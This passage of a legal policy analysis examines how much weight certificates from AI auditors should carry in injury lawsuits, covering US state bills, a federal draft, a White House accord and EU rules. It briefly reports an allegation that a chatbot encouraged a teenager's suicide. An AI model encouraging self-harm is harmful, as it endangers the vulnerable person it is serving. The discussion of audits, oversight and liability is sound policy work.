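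Suppose an IVO had verified Ms Ruiz's prescription checker for dangerous drug combinations. The developer and the pharmacy would both have the presumption. Ruiz's case against the developer would rely on the confidential report that recommended tests on kidney patients' records, which she would need to obtain. Ignoring the recommendation could defeat the presumption if the IVO had ordered it as a correction, but might not if it was only a suggestion. The pharmacist had seen the same mistake twice, and failing to report it could count against the pharmacy if the IVO's terms required it to report new risks. Ruiz would have a chance against each defendant, which she would not have had under California's first draft.

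The bill is harsher on the IVO. The attorney general must revoke its licence if a system it verified "causes a material harm of the type" the IVO was trying to prevent, although the attorney general may first let the IVO fix the problem. Read literally, this means one serious accident is enough for revocation, however good the testing was. This would make IVOs strict, but also reluctant to verify anything that millions of people use. Oddly, the developer would keep its presumption for the same injury that led to the IVO losing its licence, because the presumption depends on whether the system was verified at the time.

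A House committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026. Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favour, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists no opponents. A September 1 copy of the page lists no hearings after March 17. The legislature's two-year session ends on December 31, so the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it this month. The state's fiscal analysts, writing for the Ohio General Assembly, expected the bill to affect very few lawsuits at first if it passed.

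Connecticut lawmakers also took up IVOs in 2026, in SB 5. Virginia decided to study them first. Its HB 797 required a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### Texas and Colorado protect companies from the state

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI intended to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

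A company can avoid a penalty if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile of NIST's risk management framework, or with another recognized framework. Following the framework is not a complete defence, because the company must also have found the problem itself. It can also qualify in other ways, including by finding the violation through adversarial testing. The law does not require certification, though a company could offer an outside assessment as evidence that it followed the framework.

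This defence would not help the developer against Ruiz, since it applies only to actions brought by the attorney general. The separate Texas presumption that saved Honda from paying for a passenger's injuries would not help either, because it requires a mandatory federal standard and NIST's framework is voluntary. The developer could still tell a Texas jury that it followed the framework, and the jury could decide how much that proved.

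Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A court would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it met the law's detailed duties, including those on documentation and risk management. The presumption depended on the company's own compliance and applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. A separate defence, similar to the one in Texas, named both ISO 42001 and NIST's framework. An ISO certificate could have been useful evidence for that defence, but the company would still have had to find and cure the violation.

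None of this took effect. Colorado delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when automated systems influence important decisions about them and explaining unfavourable results. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care, so there was no longer a duty for the presumption to apply to.

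### The Great American AI Act

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4, 2026. It would make a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation responsible for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an IVO within a year and undergo an audit every six months after that. A developer that failed to do so could owe up to $1 million a day.

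An IVO would check both whether the developer had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. Illinois requires only the first check. The draft considers a framework adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard for an auditor to certify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and under the draft, the assessor would also have to put a value on benefits that have not happened yet.

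Several provisions sensibly address weaknesses in current audits. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any limits on that access. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the Center. The Center could also order another audit to "reproduce or validate" the first. With repeat audits, the Center could measure how often AI auditors miss serious problems, as the repeat surveys did for hospital accreditors. But the draft does not require the Center to order them regularly or to use a different IVO.

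The draft gives developers no defence in injury suits. A developer would still want the jury to hear that a licensed IVO had found its model's benefits greater than its risks, because a jury deciding negligence considers a similar question about whether a risk was worth taking. Ruiz could object that the finding had nothing to do with her, since an unsafe pair of pills is not a catastrophic risk under the draft. The draft defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, certain acts by an unsupervised model or loss of control.

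She might also have trouble getting the report. The draft exempts reports held by the Center from public records requests. This does not make them privileged, and the developer would have to keep its copy for five years, so she could still ask a court to order the developer to produce it.

The IVOs themselves would get much stronger protection. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed the Center's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

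Obernolte and Trahan took much of this language from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The draft even refers to "the covered countermeasure administered to" the injured person, which makes no sense for an AI audit. The mismatch is also substantive. In a public health emergency, the government may need a company to supply an unfamiliar product quickly, and it has a separate fund to compensate some of the people who are hurt. The draft's IVO provisions contain no such fund.

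A cap on damages would limit an IVO's liability but still leave it with something to lose. The proposed immunity would protect an IVO that carelessly skipped half its tests, as long as the omission was not wilful. The immunity would apply only to the worst harms, so Ruiz could still sue the IVO under ordinary law if it carelessly approved her prescription checker.

For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an accompanying document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft expressly preserves common-law remedies, so Ruiz could still sue for negligence. SB 813's sentence on audit evidence would probably survive too, because it governs how courts treat evidence,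 not how companies build models. Illinois's compulsory audits look much more vulnerable.

The audit rules would expire after the same three years. The first audit would be due after one year, so a developer would go through four or five audits before Congress had to renew the scheme. It is unclear whether an IVO would keep its immunity if somebody sued over an earlier audit after the law expired.

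The sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill. Safety groups objected to overriding state laws, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". In June, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House. Congress has not enacted it.

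### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
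2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

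The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
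| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Somewhat awkwardly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor also has no deadline to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if no one has examined a model.

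Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits or what makes an auditor independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's management system, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but she is right about the gap. Medicare does not let a hospital satisfy its conditions by hiring any inspector it chooses.

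### Could the Accord create an industry custom?

A claimant might offer the Accord as evidence of custom, which a jury can consider but does not have to follow. She would have to overcome several objections.

The companies' promise is not yet a custom, because custom is what firms in a trade actually do, and in early December the companies were still within their deadline for hiring auditors. A jury would also look at what was customary when the developer acted. If Ruiz suffered kidney failure in the summer of 2026, a practice that began the following winter would be weak evidence of what the developer should have done. Her case would be stronger if she was hurt in 2028, after the six companies had bought several rounds of audits.

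The parties could also dispute what counts as the relevant trade. The six companies that signed may make up most of the small group that builds the largest models, although Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. They are not typical of the businesses that build products on top of those models. A small firm selling software to pharmacies could reasonably say it is not in the same trade as Google and cannot afford the same precautions. Ruiz would have a much better argument against the company that supplied the underlying model.

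The custom may also be hard to define. If one signatory gives its auditor two months inside the company and another commissions a one-week review of documents, they share little beyond the custom of hiring auditors. That custom could help a claimant whose developer had no outside audit, but it would not help another claimant show that an audit was too shallow, or that any careful company would have tested for kidney patients.

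Even so, the Accord could be useful evidence before it becomes a custom. The signatories have publicly accepted that outside audits are feasible, so they would find it hard to tell a jury that an audit was impossible or unreasonable. A signatory that missed the deadline would be especially vulnerable in court. Ruiz could not sue it simply for breaking its promise to the president, but she could ask its managers why they didn't take a precaution they had endorsed.

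Defendants will want to use the same practice to show that they were careful. That argument deserves some scepticism because the likely defendants will be setting the industry custom themselves. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

The Accord probably could become evidence of custom within a few years, mainly on whether a leading developer should have had an outside audit. Courts should be careful not to give it too much weight, because companies will stop signing voluntary commitments if every promise becomes a minimum legal duty.

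### How the EU decides that an AI system conforms

The EU has long relied on private standards and private inspectors for products from toys to lifts. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends that system to "high-risk" AI. This includes systems used in hiring, credit and education, and AI safety components of products that already need outside approval.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must first meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. These requirements are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a percentage.

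Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards organizations, which are private bodies, to write them, and industry experts do much of the work. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method satisfies the law.

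The presumption depends on the official listing, so an ISO 42001 certificate does not create it. The presumption also covers only what the listed standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping does not show that a system is accurate.

The company selling recruitment software then does its own conformity assessment. It checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act, and no outsider has to approve the result. The same is true of most uses on the Act's high-risk list.

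Remote biometric identification and some other biometric systems face stricter rules. If the maker has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, it can either assess the system itself or use a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved the French breast implants. If the standards do not exist or the maker has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body. AI in products such as lifts goes through the procedure that the product's own safety law requires, which often involves a notified body.

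A notified body examines the quality system and the technical documents, and it can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use such as biometrics, and five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes the maker planned and documented in advance do not. This is a practical compromise for systems that keep learning, provided the original assessment considered the planned changes.

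Finally, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system, and adds the CE mark. It must also register most of the listed systems in an EU database. The letters "CE" alone don't show a buyer whether an outside body examined the system or the maker approved its own work.

None of this permanently binds the regulator. National authorities can investigate a system with a CE mark, and under Article 82 they can require action against one that complies with the Act but still endangers people. The EU presumption is therefore closer to modern deemed status than to the "conclusive" presumption Congress intended for hospitals in 1965. It still differs greatly from deemed status, because an outside body inspects an accredited American hospital, while the EU presumption can rest on a provider's own assessment.

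### The weaker effect of the code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their developers must document how they built the models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

No harmonised standards for these duties existed when the duties began, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until there is a standard. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to its text, and signing it is even weaker evidence than following it. The Commission can still investigate a signatory, although it must take commitments under the code into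 account when it sets a fine.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

Under the safety chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. The evaluators produce evidence for the developer and the Commission, but they do not issue a certificate, and their approval carries no legal presumption.

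### The current European timetable

The high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The standards organizations were running late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules so that companies would not have to comply before the standards were ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
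| December 9, 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Product Liability Directive therefore starts to apply a year before the first of the postponed safety duties. Until those duties apply, courts will decide whether AI products are defective without the detailed requirements that were supposed to help them.

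### Why a conforming product can still be defective

The AI Act does not cover who must compensate an injured person. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is now the main EU law on the subject. It replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, once member states have put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial later modification can bring them under the new ones.

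The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers injury, property damage or certain losses of data must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. As in American strict liability, she does not have to prove carelessness.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the relevant product safety requirements, the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of its ability to keep learning. Conformity with safety law is therefore relevant, but a product can meet every written requirement and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

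Breaking the requirements has a stronger effect than following them. If a claimant shows that a product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The maker can try to rebut this presumption, but gets no matching one for having followed the rules. In American courts, a maker's violation of a standard also helps the claimant more than a certificate helps the defendant.

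A maker has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but only if the law left it no safe way to comply, for example by demanding the feature that caused the injury. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a maker can hardly use this defence for a defect that came from following one.

If Ms Ruiz lived in the EU and the developer released the prescription checker in 2027, it would probably be a medical device. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that software that uses a patient's own data to detect dangerous drug combinations can be a medical device. Medical device law would then normally require a notified body's certificate, which the developer would offer as evidence that the checker was safe.

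Ruiz could answer that patients with weak kidneys are entitled to expect a prescription checker to work for them too. The missing tests would matter less than in a negligence claim, but if omitting them also breached a mandatory safety rule, the court would presume a defect.

She would have a better chance of seeing the evidence than most American patients who sue accredited hospitals. Once she had presented enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 would let the court order the developer to disclose relevant documents, which could include the notified body's report, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the checker was defective. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that the defect or link was likely.

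The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, given the scientific knowledge available when it released the checker. Most member states allow that defence, but it depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the notified body checked. The developer also could not use a contract term to exclude its liability to her.

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable, including makers of components, and in some circumstances importers, distributors and online platforms, but not the notified body. If the developer went bankrupt, Ruiz would have to sue the notified body under national law, as the women with the French breast implants did.

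## How much legal weight should an AI certificate carry?

Scholars and advocacy groups disagree as widely as lawmakers do about how much legal weight a certificate should carry. They mainly dispute whether a certificate should add to a developer's ordinary liability or replace part of it.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two weaknesses in current AI regulation. Officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules quickly, and when they leave the details to industry standards bodies, nobody accountable to voters makes the decisions. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would presumably have to buy the oversight they propose.

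Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but one that lowered its standards to win customers could lose its licence. For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark sketch a scheme to guard against biological weapons. A panel of experts would license testing firms whose work justified "high confidence" that a model could not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel would work out over time what that standard required.

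Because participation is compulsory, the plan does not need to reward companies with protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and the government did not formally supervise them.

Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators, which is a serious problem at the frontier. Judging a regulator by results is also much easier for car accidents than for AI-assisted biological attacks, because nobody can wait for several attacks to find out which testing firm was careless. Hadfield (2026) now presents regulatory markets as one part of a wider legal infrastructure that also includes registration of frontier models and autonomous AI agents.

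### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, built on this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He made certification voluntary, so his proposal has to give developers an incentive to seek it. A developer that passed yearly audits would have a safe harbor from claims over users' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

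Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. He argues that people can misuse intelligence in so many ways that almost any harm might count as foreseeable. He also expects claimants to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup and powered partly by an Anthropic model. If Manus had hurt somebody, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed to the harm.

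The worry about rich defendants is reasonable, but the telephone comparison is weaker than it looks. Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas developers certified under his proposal would answer mainly to a private body they had chosen.

Ball's complaint about juries has a similar gap. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asks why juries find dangers in products that expert regulators have not found. He cites a man who won $289 million from Monsanto over the weedkiller Roundup, later reduced to $21 million. At most, this supports deferring to a public agency that has examined the danger, as the Supreme Court did in *Riegel*, but it does not show that a jury should defer to a private certifier.

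Ball would let developers choose between private governance and ordinary liability, as a market test of the two systems. The test would show which system developers prefer, but the people their products might injure would not get to choose.

Fathom has asked for less legal protection for certified companies over time. Its earlier plan gave them a statutory affirmative defence against tort claims. Its current model offers "a rebuttable presumption of compliance or evidentiary support in litigation". Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios in *Bill spotlight* (2025) that certification "creates a system of less risk than the industry standard". No one has shown this yet, but a pilot in Connecticut may provide some evidence. According to Fathom, the state's legislature has passed a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organizations, whose approval would give AI companies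 evidentiary support in civil suits. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent.

### The case for keeping liability whole

The law professor Gabriel Weil takes nearly the opposite view. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) compare liability to a carbon price, because it makes the company that creates a risk pay for it. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile, when nobody knows very much, whereas liability leaves that decision to the developer, which pays more if it causes more harm.

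Weil and Arnold think it would be historically unusual to give companies a safe harbor for measures as light as transparency and outside testing, and that doing so would greatly weaken developers' incentive to do anything the certificate did not require. They do not think insurance can replace liability, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to insure itself.

Weil and Arnold disagree most sharply with Ball about liability to third parties. They would let developers and their customers divide liability by contract, but they consider liability especially important for people outside the contract, who never had a chance to bargain. Ball's safe harbor would take away claims from many of these people, such as the victim of a fraudster who used a certified model.

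Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence law, takes a middle position. He warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers, because a record of what they knew can help a claimant. He concludes that governments or independent experts must also check developers before anyone is hurt.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If a certificate had ended the case at the start, the family would have had no chance to prove that claim.

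Ramakrishnan suggests a way to encourage audits without protecting the companies that pass them. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injures somebody and had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. This would leave the claimant's rights intact, but the incentive would be weak if few claims succeeded. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also considers no-fault compensation, which would pay injured people without requiring proof of carelessness.

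### How much does a pass prove?

Developers already use test results to defend themselves. In its reply to the Raine lawsuit, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o for risks to users' mental health and that the model "passed that testing". A pass from an outside auditor should be more convincing than a pass on OpenAI's own tests, but its value depends on how often the auditor is wrong.

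In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault. An auditor fails 60 percent of the faulty systems and mistakenly fails 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | Fail the audit | Pass the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound systems | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before the audit, a given system has a 20 percent chance of being faulty. Of the 800 systems that pass, 80 are faulty, so a pass lowers that chance to 10 percent. A failure raises it to 60 percent. Either result would help a hospital choose software.

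A jury, however, only sees systems that may have hurt somebody. Suppose a faulty system is nine times as likely as a sound one to cause a particular injury. Sound systems outnumber faulty ones nine to one among those that passed, so the two groups cause equal numbers of injuries. Once the injury has happened, a certified system has a 50 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 69 percent for an unaudited one. The certificate still helps the developer, but the developer's lawyer would badly mislead the jury by saying that only one certified system in ten is faulty.

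If the auditor caught only 15 percent of faulty systems, roughly the rate that check surveys of accredited hospitals suggest, a pass would lower the original 20 percent only to 19. A pass would not lower it at all if the auditor had never looked for the fault that injured the claimant. Without measured error rates for AI audits, nobody knows which case is closest to reality.

These numbers support letting a jury hear about a certificate and what the auditor tested, but not a presumption strong enough to override the testimony of an expert who has examined the system and found the fault.

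### A precaution outside the certificate

In a second invented example, about incentives, a certified developer is considering a safety test that its certificate does not require. The test costs $1 million and would lower the chance of a $100 million harm from 3 percent to 1 percent.

If the developer has to pay for the harm whenever it happens, the test lowers its expected payments from $3 million to $1 million. The test costs $1 million, so the developer runs it. Now suppose the certificate brings a presumption that lets only 40 percent of sound claims succeed. The test then saves the developer only $0.8 million, so it skips the test. This avoids the $1 million cost of the test but exposes other people to an extra $2 million of expected harm.

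The developer skips the test whenever fewer than half of sound claims succeed. Defenders of certification can fairly reply that ordinary litigation does not deliver full liability either. Some injured people never sue, and others have a good case but cannot prove it. If only 45 percent of sound claims would succeed without the presumption, the developer would skip the test anyway. If the presumption lowered the success rate from 90 percent to 60 percent, the developer would still run the test.

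Ball also objects that only about half of the money from tort awards reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury programme. That is a good reason to look for a better way to compensate victims, but it does not change the developer's calculation, which depends on what it pays, whoever receives the money.

The certifier could fix this particular gap by adding the missing test to its standard. But the developer will often know about a new danger before the certifier does, and a presumption gives the developer less reason to act until the standard covers that danger.

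### When the developer could never pay

The best argument for certification concerns harms large enough to bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from his figures, assuming the developer has no insurance and always has to pay as much as it can.

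| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the developer will choose the basic one because it costs the developer the least. Counting the developer's expected loss, the basic programme costs it $60 million, the advanced one $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million.

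A certificate that required the advanced programme and gave complete immunity could improve on this. The developer would volunteer for it, because it would pay $50 million instead of $60 million. The expected harm would fall by half, though the victims of a catastrophe would lose their claim to the developer's $5 billion. But the developer would refuse a certificate that required the comprehensive programme, because even complete immunity is not worth $200 million to it. Only a compulsory rule would get the developer to adopt that programme, and such a rule does not have to include immunity.

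Ramakrishnan uses these figures to argue for negligence over strict liability, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to persuade a jury that it was not negligent. If the developer could be sure the advanced programme would satisfy a jury, ordinary negligence law would give it the same incentive as the certificate. The certificate's advantage is that it makes the outcome more certain.

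This argument does not apply to Ms Ruiz's kidney failure or most other individual injuries, which a large developer can afford to pay for. It also counts against one of Ball's variations, which would keep the full safe harbor for incidents below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage and weaken or remove it above that. That variation would remove liability for the smaller harms, where the developer can pay and the threat of a lawsuit works best.

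### Comparing the design choices

The effect of a certificate also depends on how the scheme works. The evidence for different safeguards is uneven:

| Design choice | The danger it addresses | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks and pays the auditor | Lenient auditors get more work | Strong, from the Gujarat experiment, though it changed several things at once |
| The government repeats some audits | Nobody notices what auditors miss | Good for measuring errors, but weaker for preventing them |
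| Protection covers only the risks examined | A certificate blocks unrelated claims | Mostly legal reasoning and individual cases |
| The certificate expires | The product changes | No measurements of how long is safe |
| Concealment ends the protection | The developer misleads the auditor | Concealment happens, but nobody has measured whether this rule deters it |
| Injured people can sue the auditor | A careless auditor loses nothing | Court cases, but no measured effect on quality |

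Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* recommends keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. This is sensible, but it leaves open who picks the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This is the AI proposal closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would come closer still if the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies.

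AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money. That gives the insurer a good reason to be strict, but only if injured people can still sue the developer.

Ball's proposal, which no one has tested, would let developers choose their certifier but discourage them from choosing a lax one. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, all its clients would lose their protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. The threat might work while certifiers were small, but the government would find it much harder to revoke the licence of one that covered half the industry, just as CMS rarely ends a hospital's Medicare agreement.

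Government rechecks would provide the error rates that the first invented example had to assume. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could audit random samples of regulated companies' transactions, or try to break into systems that a private regulator has approved. A legislature that started by treating certificates as ordinary evidence could use the results to decide whether to give certificates more weight.

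The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. A wide audit is therefore better for finding problems, but the legal protection should cover no more than what the auditor examined. Ohio's bill largely follows this limit on protection.

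The right expiry date is harder to choose. Ball proposes yearly audits, although he notes that developers update their models almost every week. A certificate could instead expire after a fixed period or a substantial change, whichever came first, much as it would under the EU's AI Act. This would still leave disputes about which changes were substantial.

Ball's exception for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct is wider than one for fraud alone, but a claimant would still need evidence of what the developer knew, and possibly an expert to interpret it. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, so they may not want to testify against them. It would be fairer to make a developer that wants the certificate's protection show what it told the auditor.

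The evidence on auditor liability is the hardest to interpret. The credit rating agencies had neither liability nor formal supervision before 2008, so their failure does not show which would have done more to prevent it.
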